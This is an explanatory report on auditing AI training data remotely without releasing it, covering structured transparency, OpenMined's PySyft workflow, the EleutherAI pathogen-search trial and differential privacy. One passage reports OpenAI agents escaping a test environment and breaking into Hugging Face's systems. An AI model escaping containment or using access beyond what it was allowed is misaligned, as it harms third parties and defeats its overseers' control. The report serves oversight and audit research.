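# Auditing AI Training Data and Training Remotely, Without Releasing the Data

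## The access problem and the idea of structured transparency

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of how an organisation built it, by a party outside that organisation. The developer is the organisation that holds the data or the model. The auditor is the outside party, who asks questions and must be able to trust the answers. In a remote query audit, the auditor writes a program that runs on data the auditor never sees, and only approved results come out. The idea grew out of research on data privacy, where hospitals and statistics offices held records that researchers could have used but nobody could safely hand over.

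Demand for outside audits is rising. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Hiring auditors does not determine what they will be able to examine.

An auditor might ask whether a model's training data contains detailed material on a dangerous pathogen. Some developers already say they have excluded such material. The training data of Evo 2, a model of DNA, leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants), and that of ESM3-open, a protein model, leaves out a large set of viral proteins. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), such filtering has been the usual safeguard for biological models.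 It can work for language models too. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested removing text on dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons, before training. The resulting models kept their general abilities, scored low on proxy tests of biothreat knowledge, and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training aimed at restoring that knowledge. A developer's statement that it filtered its data is therefore a safety claim, and someone should be able to check it.

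A developer's account of its training data does not establish what the data contains. The developer might lie, but honest error is probably more common. A filter can miss a document in another language or a badly scanned paper, and the people who built the filter will report what they meant it to remove. Outsiders seldom get more than the developer's account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products, and argues that meaningful assurance requires independent access to what is not public.

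Training data may be hazardous, and giving an auditor a copy creates another place from which it can leak. A copy also doesn't prove that the auditor has received all the data, because a developer can delete the offending files before sending the rest, and the auditor can't tell from the remaining files that any are missing.

### What there is to audit, and what each side wants

Training data is the text, images or biological sequences that a model learns from. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that turn an input into an output. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that the developer saves partway through training. A log is a record that a system writes as it runs. A user log holds what people typed or clicked and what they got back, while a training log holds settings and error rates step by step. The training process is everything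 that led from the data to the weights, including the filtering, the order of the data, and the code.

With the weights, an auditor can test whether the model contains information about the pathogen, but some of what it contains may not appear in its answers, and good test results don't show where the information came from. User logs show whether anyone has obtained this information from the model. The auditor needs the training data to check whether it included the information, and evidence about the training process to check whether the developer trained on the filtered version.

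Developers want to protect their trade secrets, their users' personal information and the security of the weights. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that giving even a company's own auditors wider access to weights or training pipelines could lead to catastrophic misuse or threats to national security. It also says that auditors with less than some minimum of access can offer only limited assurance. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, arguing that findings could expose trade secrets.

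Auditors want to confirm a developer's claims and to raise issues the developer overlooked. *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else*, by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for remote audits, calls these aims validation and coverage. OpenMined's *Response to the NTIA on AI Accountability*, a submission to a US telecommunications agency, argues that auditors want answers and have no real use for billions of data points. That is right for the pathogen question, which a count of matching documents would answer, but less obviously right for an auditor who does not yet know what to look for.

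### Open release, on-site access and fixed interfaces

Open release gives auditors the most access, since anyone can download the data or the weights, test them by any method and repeat someone else's test. But the developer permanently loses control of what it releases. OpenMined argues that confidentiality agreements help little because an owner can hardly enforce them once it has shared the information. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) also object that a company that openly releases a model decides alone, for the whole public, that a technology with dangerous uses should be freely available.

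On-site access keeps the data in place and brings the auditor to it. The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers in the United States are a mature example. According to the Census Bureau's *Secure Research Environment*, researchers enter with a badge, under security cameras, and work at terminals that only display what a server in Maryland sends. They cannot bring a laptop, reach the internet or download anything, and staff monitor all activity. Researchers first need a background investigation, fingerprinting and sworn status. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) puts the expected wait at 12 to 24 weeks and notes that wrongful disclosure is punishable by up to five years in prison. Researchers can take results out of the center only after a review.

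This arrangement is slow for researchers, but they can see the real records and adjust their analysis when they find something unexpected. The data holder has to provide secure rooms and staff and vet visitors, who still see the confidential records. The arrangement also suits AI audits imperfectly, because a developer under audit has a stake in every result, while the Census Bureau is not usually the subject of the research done in its centres.

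A recent case suggests how much that stake can narrow an inquiry. After OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation. They worked from seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites the episode as evidence that it is still unresolved how much authority an auditor has.

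The cheapest of the older forms is an application programming interface (API), a fixed menu of requests that outside software can send to the developer's system. Auditors don't have to travel, and many can use it at once. But they can ask only what the menu allows, and each new type of question requires more engineering work from the developer. An API to a model would let an auditor ask about the pathogen and read the reply. That reply would be evidence about the model's behaviour, but only weak evidence about its training data. Such access can also leak information, and people have used it to extract training data and to train imitations of the model.

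Goyal and colleagues tested how much deeper access helps an auditor by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying what they could see. When the task was to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions differed between two groups of people, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than seeing the classifier's internals. In another task, the auditor had to catch a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another, and access to the internal layers was decisive. Both tasks used small classifiers trained for the experiment, so the size of the effects may not carry over to large commercial models. The contrast still makes sense, because outputs alone can be enough when the auditor assumes the developer's replies are honest but are a poor basis for testing that assumption.

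### Structured transparency

Each of these forms grants or withholds access to a dataset, a room, or a menu of functions. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) starts instead with who should learn what information, when, and what they may then do with it. Structured transparency aims to let information be used for an agreed purpose while preventing every other use. People pursued this aim long before the term existed. For example, a secret ballot produces a public total without showing how anyone voted, and a sniffer dog can clear a suitcase without revealing what is in it.

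Trask and colleagues trace the difficulty to three problems. The copy problem is that whoever receives information can do what they like with it. The bundling problem is that one fact often cannot be shared without revealing others. For example, a driving licence shows its holder's address as well as proving their age. The recursive oversight problem is that a trusted overseer sent in to check the information learns everything, so somebody has to watch the overseer. Bluemke and colleagues added the edit problem, in which a holder alters information before sharing it and the recipient cannot tell. For example, a developer might delete pathogen files before an audit.

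The framework has five components. In the ideal flow for the pathogen audit, the auditor would learn only how many training documents match a list of pathogen terms and sequences.

Input privacy means that a computation can use information without showing it to the people who run or request the computation. It lets an auditor's program read the training data without revealing the data to the auditor. It can also keep the auditor's information from the developer, such as a good list of dangerous sequences, which is itself sensitive. Several techniques make this possible. A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a computer, built so that even the machine's operator cannot read its contents. Secure multi-party computation uses cryptography to let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data that stays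 encrypted. It needs heavy computation even for simple tasks, while multi-party computation needs less but sends many more messages between the parties. When several organisations hold the data, federated analysis sends the code to each of them and combines only the partial results.

Output privacy concerns what a recipient can work out from the answer. Suppose an auditor's query returns a count of 412 documents, and the same query with one website left out returns 397. The auditor then knows that the website supplied 15 of the documents. With enough narrow queries like this, the auditor could reconstruct much of what the developer wanted to keep private. The main defence is differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one record's presence can change a released answer, in practice by adding random noise. Noise does little harm to a count in the hundreds, but differential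 privacy is poorly suited to checking whether the data contains even one matching document, because it hides the presence of any single record.

Input verification is assurance about what went into the computation. The auditor needs to know that the data is authentic, meaning that it is the real training data, complete and unaltered, because a count of zero means nothing if the program ran on a cleaned copy. The basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length. The common SHA-256 function always returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from a hash to an unknown file, though anyone who can guess the file can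 hash the guess and compare.

These properties make a hash useful as a commitment, a published value that fixes a dataset or model without revealing it. To keep others from confirming guesses about a file's contents, the developer can add a secret random string to the file before hashing it. If the developer publishes the hash of its training data in March and an auditor's program runs in October, the program can hash the data again and compare the two hashes. A match shows that the data hasn't changed since March, but not that the model was trained on it.

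Digital signatures, which tie a piece of data to whoever vouches for it, have the same limit. A university's signature on a diploma is useful evidence because the university is not the job applicant. In an audit of training data, the signer is often the developer itself, so the signature makes the developer accountable for its claim but doesn't show that the claim is true. Some signature schemes may also be insecure. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) concludes from a US government warning that 256-bit elliptic curves, the basis of many signature schemes, are probably broken or much weaker than engineers had thought. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose researchers found the weaknesses, state that the US post-quantum standards are unaffected, so a new audit scheme should use signatures from those standards. The warning, as Valsorda quotes it, does not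 mention any hash functions.

Output verification assures an auditor that their program ran as written and that the number returned is the one it produced. Without it, a developer could run a less thorough search, or run the right one and report a different number. One safeguard is attestation, a hardware-signed statement of exactly what software an enclave is running. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was done correctly and reveals nothing about its secret inputs beyond the result. In older kinds of auditing, the verifier had to see the material to check it, as a tax inspector reads the accounts. Trask and colleagues expect the most from combining output verification with input privacy, because even a small organisation could then audit information it is not entitled to see.

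Flow governance determines who can approve a question and who can change the rules. If the developer alone approves queries, it can refuse the pathogen question because it already knows the answer. Control can instead be shared among several parties, just as some safe-deposit boxes open only with more than one key. Multi-party computation can enforce such a rule in software by keeping the data locked unless enough of the chosen parties take part. Trask and colleagues note that the tools will enforce a bad arrangement as readily as a good one, and they ask for whom an "ideal" flow is ideal. This matters in an audit because a developer that designs the system alone has every reason to include input and output privacy, which protect it, but may well leave out the two kinds of verification, which protect the auditor against the developer.

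The 2020 paper dealt mainly with personal data. Bluemke and colleagues carried the scheme over to AI governance, with a private model in the place of the private records. An owner could let researchers run particular tests on the weights without giving them the weights, and could prove which version they had tested. A public registry of audited models would then let the maker of, say, a children's education app check that the model behind it is the one that passed. They also argue for open, compatible standards, so that no single company ends up owning the machinery of auditing. All this is a design argument, without a measured system behind it, and on input privacy the 2023 paper repeats the earlier judgement that the field lacked general-purpose software for widespread use. The techniques now on offer for each component, some far better tested than others, are these:

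| Component | What it secures in the pathogen audit | Main techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The program reads the training data; the auditor does not | Secure enclaves, secure multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption, federated analysis |
| Output privacy | The count does not expose individual documents | Differential privacy |
| Input verification | The program ran on the real and complete training data | Hashes and commitments, digital signatures, zero-knowledge proofs |
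| Output verification | The count is what the auditor's program produced | Attestation, zero-knowledge proofs |
| Flow governance | No party can change the rules alone | Approval by several parties, secure multi-party computation |

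## How a remote query audit runs, from mock data to released answer

OpenMined built PySyft, an open-source Python library, to run remote query audits. The auditor proposes a question and receives the answer once the developer has approved the question. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025), the auditor learns nothing else about the developer's systems. The question is a program, so the auditor can ask for anything Python can compute, not only the queries an API offers.

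### The workflow in PySyft

OpenMined demonstrates the workflow on a small log of prompts and replies from GPT-2, an early language model, and the same steps apply to a training dataset. The developer starts a server and loads the private log along with mock data, which consists of invented records with the same structure. The auditor opens an account, downloads the mock data and writes a program that works on it. In the demonstration, this program uses a ready-made hate-speech classifier to score GPT-2's replies for toxicity.

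The auditor then submits the program with a short description of the project. The developer reads the program, runs it on the real log and looks at the result. If the developer is willing to release the result, they put it on the server and the auditor downloads it. The two sides usually talk during this process, and the developer may suggest changes or explain quirks in the data.

| Step | What the developer sees | What the auditor sees |
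|---|---|---|
| Developer loads the data | Private and mock versions | Mock version and a description of the dataset |
| Auditor writes and tests the program | Nothing yet | The program's output on mock data |
| Auditor submits the program | The full program, the project description, the auditor's name and email address | A pending request |
| Developer reviews and runs the program | Its output on mock and on private data | Nothing new |
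| Developer decides | The result it is about to release | The result, or a refusal |

So the developer learns the question and the answer before the auditor has the answer. In the pathogen audit, the developer would also see the auditor's list of search terms.

In the simplest deployment, one server holds both the mock and private data. A more cautious developer can use two servers with no network connection between them, as in the example code in OpenMined's *llm-training-data-eval* (2024). Auditors can reach the "low-side" server, which holds only mock data. The "high-side" server holds the private data inside the developer's own network, and a staff member transfers approved results from it to the low-side server. An auditor who broke into the low-side server would find no private records. According to OpenMined's *Requests API (.requests)*, approval on a low-side server lets the auditor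 collect a result but not run anything.

OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* describes two basic rules that PySyft enforces to limit how an auditor can use a program the developer has approved. The first ties the program to a named dataset, so an auditor can't run a search approved for the training data on user logs. The second limits the number of runs, usually to one. Without this limit, an auditor could repeat a count as the developer added files and compare the totals.

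Mock data can leak the private data it stands in for if it isn't made carefully. *Part 1* of OpenMined's PySyft tutorial makes a mock version of a table of breast-cancer measurements. It adds the column's average and a random number between 0 and 1 to each value, and shuffles the diagnoses. OpenMined leaves it to the data holder to judge whether a method like this leaks anything, and this one does. Suppose a column averages 650 and one patient's value is 1,000. The mock value is then about 1,650, and the mock column averages about 1,300. Anyone who knows the method can subtract half of that average from the mock value and recover the patient's measurement to within about one unit. The random number hides only small measurements. The tutorial uses a public dataset, so it exposes nobody, but a developer who used the same method on private records could expose most of them before the audit began.

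For a training dataset, a safer mock would be a set of documents written from scratch with the same fields as the real ones. The auditor can use them to check that the program runs, but not whether it will find what the auditor is looking for, because their contents are made up.

### What the reviewer looks for

The reviewer has to protect the data from malicious code and from well-intentioned code that reveals too much. OpenMined's *Part 4*, a later stage of the same tutorial, calls for a privacy check against the data holder's release rules and a security check for malicious code. OpenMined's *Data Owner*, a guide for organisations that let outsiders train models on their data, gives a more concrete checklist. The reviewer confirms who submitted the job and which dataset it will use, then checks that the code does only what the proposal describes and relies only on trusted libraries. The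 code should not export raw rows or contain print statements, which can copy private records into a log.

Checking the libraries can be the largest part of the work. The toxicity program in OpenMined's demonstration is only a few lines long, but it loads a pretrained classifier that somebody else wrote, and the reviewer has to trust that classifier too.

Leaks are hardest to catch when the output looks harmless. A program could encode a paragraph of private text as a long number and return it as an "average score". A reviewer who reads every line of the code might notice, but a simpler defence is to limit the form of the answer, for example to a whole number below a million, which can't encode a whole paragraph.

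It also helps for the reviewer to run the program on mock data first. If the auditor has fixed the program's source of randomness, the reviewer should get the same output as the auditor, which is some evidence that the submitted program is the one the auditor tested. But a malicious program could recognise the mock data and behave well only on that data, so the reviewer still has to read the code and inspect the real output. In the guide for data owners, the job runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with read-only access to the private files, and the reviewer can stop it at any time.

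All this takes the time of someone who can read Python and knows which facts the developer considers sensitive, and a developer that serves fifty auditors needs a department of such reviewers. A case study on the UK government's website, *OpenMined*, counts it as an advantage that developers can review requests whenever it suits them. But auditors may wait a long time as a result, because investigations seldom consist of one question and every new search term needs another submission. If each review takes two days, an auditor who revises a search twenty times will spend eight working weeks waiting.

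### What automatic approval would need

OpenMined planned early for some reviews to happen without a human reviewer. In October 2022 its engineer Teo Milea presented the options to a working group on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. They ranged from manual approval of each request to an automated process, according to TensorFlow's *Notes from the SIG Federated meeting on 10/13/2022* (2022). The automated process would require differential privacy, set a privacy budget (a cap on the total privacy loss across an auditor's queries), and scan the submitted code for operations such as reading the server's files.

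The scan would guard against malicious code, while the other two measures would limit what an honest answer reveals. Simpler rules could release only totals and averages, or limit how much data a program can return. PySyft lets developers write such rules, but OpenMined says the software does not supply them by default. The UK case study describes PySyft automatically enforcing a privacy budget in the platform pilots, so some form of the feature has existed. OpenMined's *syft-code-queue*, a separate tool for queuing jobs, requires manual approval by design, and anyone who wants automation has to add it from outside.

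OpenMined's newer software automates much less than the 2022 plan proposed. According to the documentation page *Auto-approval*, a data holder can have the system automatically accept a job if it comes from a listed user, contains exactly the expected files, and includes a script whose hash matches that of a script the data holder has already approved. The page warns against relying on filenames, since an attacker can give any program the expected name.

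Two details of this scheme matter for an audit. First, it accepts shortened hashes, and one example uses only the first six characters. Six characters have only about 17 million combinations, so an attacker with an ordinary laptop could keep altering a comment in a malicious script and get a matching hash within minutes. A developer should therefore use the full hash. Second, an example configuration fixes the contents of the main script but not of the parameters file. If the search terms are in that file, the auditor can change them without another review. That would remove most of the waiting, but it would also let through a very narrow query that a human reviewer might have refused.

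An approved script with adjustable parameters is close to an API, except that the auditor wrote it. It suits an audit that a regulator repeats every month, such as a count of documents matching an updated list. It does not help an auditor with a new kind of question, whose program has no approved hash and still needs review. More secure hardware does not remove the need for review either. A secure enclave can show that exactly the agreed code ran, but, as *Auditor in a box* points out, the two sides must first agree on what that code should do.

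### OpenMined's five setups

The workflow above is the first of five setups that OpenMined proposed in June 2023. A developer would choose among them based on its budget, how much the two sides trust each other, and what the auditor wants to ask. None requires the developer to trust the auditor.

Setup 1 is the cheapest and least flexible. It covers fixed datasets, such as a training dataset or a user log. Setups 2 and 3 widen the range of questions an auditor can ask, and setups 3 to 5 add layers of verification. OpenMined expects that a developer would find it very difficult to fake, swap or tamper with the assets under audit in setup 5.

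With setup 1 the developer could do this easily. OpenMined says the auditor must trust that the assets are genuine, because the auditor never sees them. In the demonstration, the developer also runs the program itself and deposits the output for the auditor to collect, and nothing prevents it from depositing a different number. OpenMined asks in its post how auditors can know that their results are not fake, but leaves the answer for later instalments. Setup 1 therefore provides input privacy and, through the developer's review, some output privacy, but it lacks input and output verification.

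Setup 1 is still useful where the developer has little reason to cheat, or where a false answer would carry a heavy penalty and someone might later expose it. It also gives the developer an easy way to practice answering outside questions. But an auditor who suspects the developer of hiding something gains little from Setup 1.

The later setups remain less developed. *AI Auditing*, OpenMined's index of its articles on the subject, lists part 1 of the series but no part 2. Beers and Toner say the pilot at Dailymotion, a video platform, used setup 1, and they describe a more elaborate trial with secure enclaves. They treat stronger verification as future work, including ways to stop a developer from deleting a model's logs before an audit or replacing the audited model afterwards. OpenMined was also developing a way for auditors to keep their code private. That would protect a sensitive list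 of search terms, but it would make the review harder because the developer could no longer read the program.

### The EleutherAI audit

The pathogen audit has had a small-scale trial. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group known for its open language models, acted as the developer and hosted a non-public training dataset. An outside evaluator used PySyft to check whether the dataset contained information about particular biological agents. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes the trial, and EleutherAI published a matching account with the same figures.

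The dataset held over 200,000 documents from three sources: Falcon-RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages; OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and answers for training chatbots; and a non-public set from the UK AI Safety Institute with a high concentration of sensitive material on three organisms. The partners picked fairly benign organisms to stand in for dangerous pathogens: *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium often used in basic research; the influenza virus; and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which is harmless in most adults but can cause disease in children and elderly people.

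The evaluator searched for them by TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. This standard method gives a document a high score for a word if the word appears often in that document but in few others. In a common version, the score is

term frequency × log(N / n)

where the term frequency is the number of times the word occurs in the document, N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number of documents that contain the word. Suppose "subtilis" appears in 20 documents out of 200,000. The ratio is 10,000, and its natural logarithm is about 9.2, so a document that mentions the word three times scores about 27.6. A word like "the" appears in nearly every document, so its ratio is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and it adds almost nothing however often it occurs. The search then returns the documents with the highest scores.

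TF-IDF's rarity weighting matters most when a query has several words, because it makes the unusual ones count for more. The reported queries had one word each, and a single word has the same weight in every document, so the ranking depended only on how often the word occurred. In this trial TF-IDF was therefore little more than a keyword search and could not find a document that described an organism under another name.

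The partners measured the search's precision and recall. Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant. Recall is the share of relevant documents in the dataset that the search returned. If a dataset contains 10 relevant documents and a search returns 12 documents, of which 6 are relevant, the search's precision is 6/12, or 0.50, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60.

| Search word | Recall | Precision | Share of the dataset returned |
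|---|---|---|---|
| "influenza" | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.03% |
| "RSV" | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.03% |
| "subtilis" | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01% |

OpenMined also reports that the evaluation flagged roughly 60 documents in total. That does not obviously match the percentages, since 0.03% of 200,000 is already 60 for the RSV query alone, and OpenMined does not explain the difference. Either way, the numbers are small enough that a few documents more or less would noticeably change the precision and recall.

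The search worked best for "subtilis", which OpenMined attributes to the word having fewer written variations. The other two words are less distinctive. "RSV" also stands for the Revised Standard Version of the Bible, which web pages often quote, while a medical document may write out the virus's name in full. Many pages mention influenza in passing, and others call it flu. OpenMined found that many of the documents the search missed were about products and reagents, the materials laboratories buy for experiments. This gap matters for an audit of dangerous knowledge, because auditors searching for pathogens might well be looking for practical laboratory information.

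OpenMined notes that the aim was a yes-or-no answer about whether the dataset contained the organisms, so the search didn't have to find every relevant document. OpenMined puts more weight on recall, since large models can learn from even a few loosely related documents. Moderate recall is often enough for a yes-or-no answer. If a dataset contains five relevant documents and a search has a 57% chance of finding each one, the chance of missing all five is about 1.5%. But this assumes the search misses each document independently. If all five are reagent listings, it might miss them all.

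About eight in nine of the documents returned for "RSV" were irrelevant, so a dataset with no information on the virus would have produced nearly as many hits. An auditor who received only the count could not have told the two cases apart. Someone therefore has to look at the documents. In this trial, EleutherAI inspected the flagged documents before releasing anything, and the evaluator received only a summary. In an adversarial audit, only the developer could tell real hits from false ones, and it would have an interest in calling real ones false. OpenMined suggests that a developer might release small samples so that the auditor can study the errors. This would help, provided that the auditor's program picked the samples at random.

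The partners could calculate precision and recall only because they knew which documents were relevant. An auditor of a real training dataset would not know this, so OpenMined concludes that auditors must independently measure how well their method performs before they run it remotely. For this, they need a separate test collection that resembles the hidden data and includes documents known to be relevant. Mock data is unsuitable because its contents are invented.

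An auditor can use the error rates from such a test to interpret a bare count. Suppose that in the test, a search finds 57% of relevant documents and wrongly flags 2 in every 10,000 irrelevant ones. The same search then returns 60 hits from 200,000 hidden documents. About 40 of these are probably false alarms. If the other 20 are 57% of the relevant documents, the dataset contains about 35. This estimate is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the search wrongly flags 3 in 10,000 on the hidden data, false alarms alone would account for all 60 hits, and the dataset may contain nothing relevant.

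To predict how a search will perform on the hidden data, the auditor should use its false-alarm rate on the test collection, not its precision, because precision depends on how common relevant documents are. If half the test documents are about influenza, a mediocre search for influenza documents will look very precise on the test but return mostly irrelevant pages from the open web. The test collection also has to match the hidden data in language and quality.

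The project succeeded as a trial of the workflow. The evaluator wrote a custom search, EleutherAI ran it, and a summary was released without the documents. But the task was easier than a real training-data audit because the two partners were cooperating, two of the three sources were publicly available, and the dataset was tiny by commercial standards. If a dataset contained a billion documents, a search that returned 0.03% of them would flag 300,000, far more than anyone could inspect by hand before release. The partners considered semantic search, which compares meanings instead of exact words, but did not test it. They also left it to future work to prove that the search had run as specified on the promised data.

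### PySyft since the trial

The UK case study, written after the platform pilots ended in November 2023, cautioned that PySyft was not ready for use on private data without OpenMined's help. A newer package, *Syft-client* on PyPI, keeps the same basic exchange but sends jobs and results through Google Drive, so organisations don't need to set up a new server. The data holder still approves each job and runs it on its own machine, where the private data stays. The auditor's code and any released results pass through Google Drive, which matters if either is sensitive.

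The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 to study evaluations in which data, models or tests must stay confidential. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) names PySyft as part of the infrastructure. OpenMined also lists active projects with the US Census Bureau and the statistics offices of Italy and Canada, and says Reddit uses its infrastructure for external researchers.

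Recent work on AI systems has focused on testing models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a pilot in which outside evaluators tested a Google Gemini model without seeing its weights, while Google could not see their test questions. PySyft coordinated the submissions and approvals, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The evaluators did not query the model's training data.

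The EleutherAI project is the only audit of training data in OpenMined's index. Others have investigated training data without a developer's cooperation. In April 2025, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss looked for evidence that OpenAI had trained its models on books from the publisher O'Reilly Media. They compared how the models responded to public and non-public text. A study like this needs nobody's approval, but it infers what was in the data from the model's responses, which is weaker evidence than a search of the data itself.

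## Limiting what the answers reveal

A developer that checks every answer can still give away a secret, because two answers together may reveal what neither reveals alone. Suppose an auditor queries a chatbot's user log to find how many users in one town have asked about HIV drugs. The answer is 213. The auditor then asks the same question but leaves out users who joined on 4 May, and the answer is 212. A reviewer would probably approve either count. But if only one person in the town joined on 4 May, the auditor now knows that this person asked about HIV drugs. Privacy researchers call this a differencing attack. It can happen by accident when an audit repeats a count every day, because each count can be compared with the one from the day before.

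Simple defences don't stop it. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) considers a system that returns zero for any count below a threshold. An attacker can work out a hidden count by subtracting one count above the threshold from another. The system could instead add −1, 0 or 1 at random to each answer, but the attacker can repeat the question and average the replies. Reusing the same noise for a repeated question helps only a little, because the attacker can get the same total by adding up age groups, then regions, then days of the week, and average the results.

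*QueryCheetah* (2024) describes a program that searches for sets of queries that expose a fact about one person. When the program could use only a limited query language, pairs of the kind above accounted for 98% of its accuracy. A reviewer therefore has to compare each new question with all the earlier ones, including those from other auditors who might share their results. For 100 questions, that means checking 4,950 pairs.

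### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces this pairwise checking with a limit that holds for any set of questions. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006. Let M be a program that adds randomness to its answer, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one contains a record the other lacks. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

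Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped, so adding or removing one record can make any answer more or less likely by a factor of at most e^ε. The number ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. When ε is small, the program is nearly as likely to give any particular answer with a person's record as without it, so the answer reveals little about whether the record is there. A common variant adds a tiny constant, δ, to the right-hand side to allow for rare failures.

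The usual way to achieve this for a number is the Laplace mechanism. It adds random noise x drawn from the distribution with density

(1 / 2b) × e^(−|x| / b), where b = Δ / ε

Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one record can change the true answer. For a count, Δ is 1. The distribution has a sharp peak at the true answer and falls away evenly on both sides. Adding one record moves the peak by at most one, which changes the height of the curve at any point by a factor of at most e^(1/b). This equals e^ε, the limit in the definition.

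The noise has a standard deviation of √2 × b, which for a count is about 1.4/ε. The last column below shows the highest probability someone could assign to a person's record being in the data after seeing one answer, if they initially thought the chance was 50%.

| ε | Largest change in the probability of an answer (e^ε) | Standard deviation of the noise on a count | A 50% suspicion can rise to |
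|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 times | 141 | 50.2% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 14 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 1.4 | 73% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 0.14 | 99.995% |

With ε at 0.1, a count of two million would typically be off by less than a thousandth of one percent. The same noise makes a count of 60 unreliable. The auditor could easily receive 35 or 85 instead, and one answer in twenty would be off by more than 30.

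Cummings and Sarathy (2024) point out in *Centering Policy and Practice* that the guarantee of differential privacy is relative. It limits what someone can learn because a person's record was included, but not everything they can learn about that person. If an audit shows that nearly everyone in a town asked a chatbot about a flood, anyone can guess that a particular resident did too, even if that resident's records were never in the log. The guarantee is also worst-case, meaning it holds even against an attacker who already knows every other record. Some organisations that use differential privacy consider this stricter than they need, and it makes their results less accurate.

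### How privacy losses add up

If an auditor asks two questions, the factors multiply, and e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ equals e^(ε₁+ε₂). The losses therefore add up:

total ε = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₖ

Researchers call this rule composition, and it makes a privacy budget possible because each answer uses up a known part of the total. With a total of ε = 1, an auditor can ask for ten counts at ε = 0.1 each. A hundred counts would get only ε = 0.01 each, and the noise in each would have a standard deviation of 141. The averaging attack, repeating one count a hundred times at ε = 0.1 and averaging the replies, would still reduce the standard deviation to about 1.4, but it would use ε = 10, ten times the total budget.

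Some sets of questions use less of the privacy budget than the sum of their ε values. If each user belongs to exactly one age group, an auditor can ask for the count in every group at ε = 0.1 and use only 0.1 in total, because each user affects only one count. Versions of differential privacy that include δ also allow tighter accounting, in which the total ε for a long series of queries grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries.

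Budgets most constrain auditors who don't yet know what they are looking for. Such an auditor might normally try twenty searches and discard nineteen, but here the discarded searches also use up the budget. Mock data helps little because its contents are invented.

### Rare content and small groups

Because differential privacy hides single records, it also obscures dangerous or illegal content that appears only a few times. Suppose an auditor wants to distinguish a dataset with no matching documents from one with a few, and accepts a 5% chance of error in either case. If ε is 0.1 and Laplace noise is added to the count, the second dataset would need about 46 matching documents. The auditor would set the threshold at 23, halfway between 0 and 46, because the noise exceeds 23 in a given direction about 5% of the time. A better mechanism could lower the number somewhat, but the definition of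 differential privacy makes the task impossible with fewer than 30 documents. The chance of raising the alarm must increase 19-fold, from 5% to 95%, and 29 records can change a probability by a factor of at most e^2.9, or about 18.

This assumes the search makes no mistakes. A keyword search like the one in the EleutherAI audit also flags irrelevant documents, so its answers contain those errors as well as the noise.

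For some illegal material, such as images of child abuse, even one item matters. To detect one item with the same 5% error rates, the Laplace mechanism would need an ε of about 4.6, which allows a hundredfold change in probability and offers little protection. For other material, such as published papers on a pathogen, the developer could reasonably leave out the noise, because an exact count may harm nobody. User logs are more difficult, because an exact count could expose the few people who asked a chatbot how to grow a pathogen, and those are the people the auditor wants to count.

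Small demographic groups have the same problem. Suppose a moderation system wrongly flags 12 of 60 users in a small group and 1,200 of 12,000 in a large one. The small group's error rate is 20%, twice the large group's. Noise with a standard deviation of 14 could turn the 12 into 0 or 26, but would hardly affect the 1,200. A presentation of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* warns that noise affects small groups more and that differential privacy can create or amplify systemic bias.

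For larger groups, the added noise makes audits only slightly less accurate. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits for racial disparities in two models, one predicting whether people on parole would reoffend and the other predicting public health insurance coverage. In one set of tests, the auditor received only noisy counts of each group's correct and incorrect predictions. These counts gave reliable results even at ε = 0.05 when the sample had more than 5,000 people, but with 1,000 people, ε had to be about 0.5.

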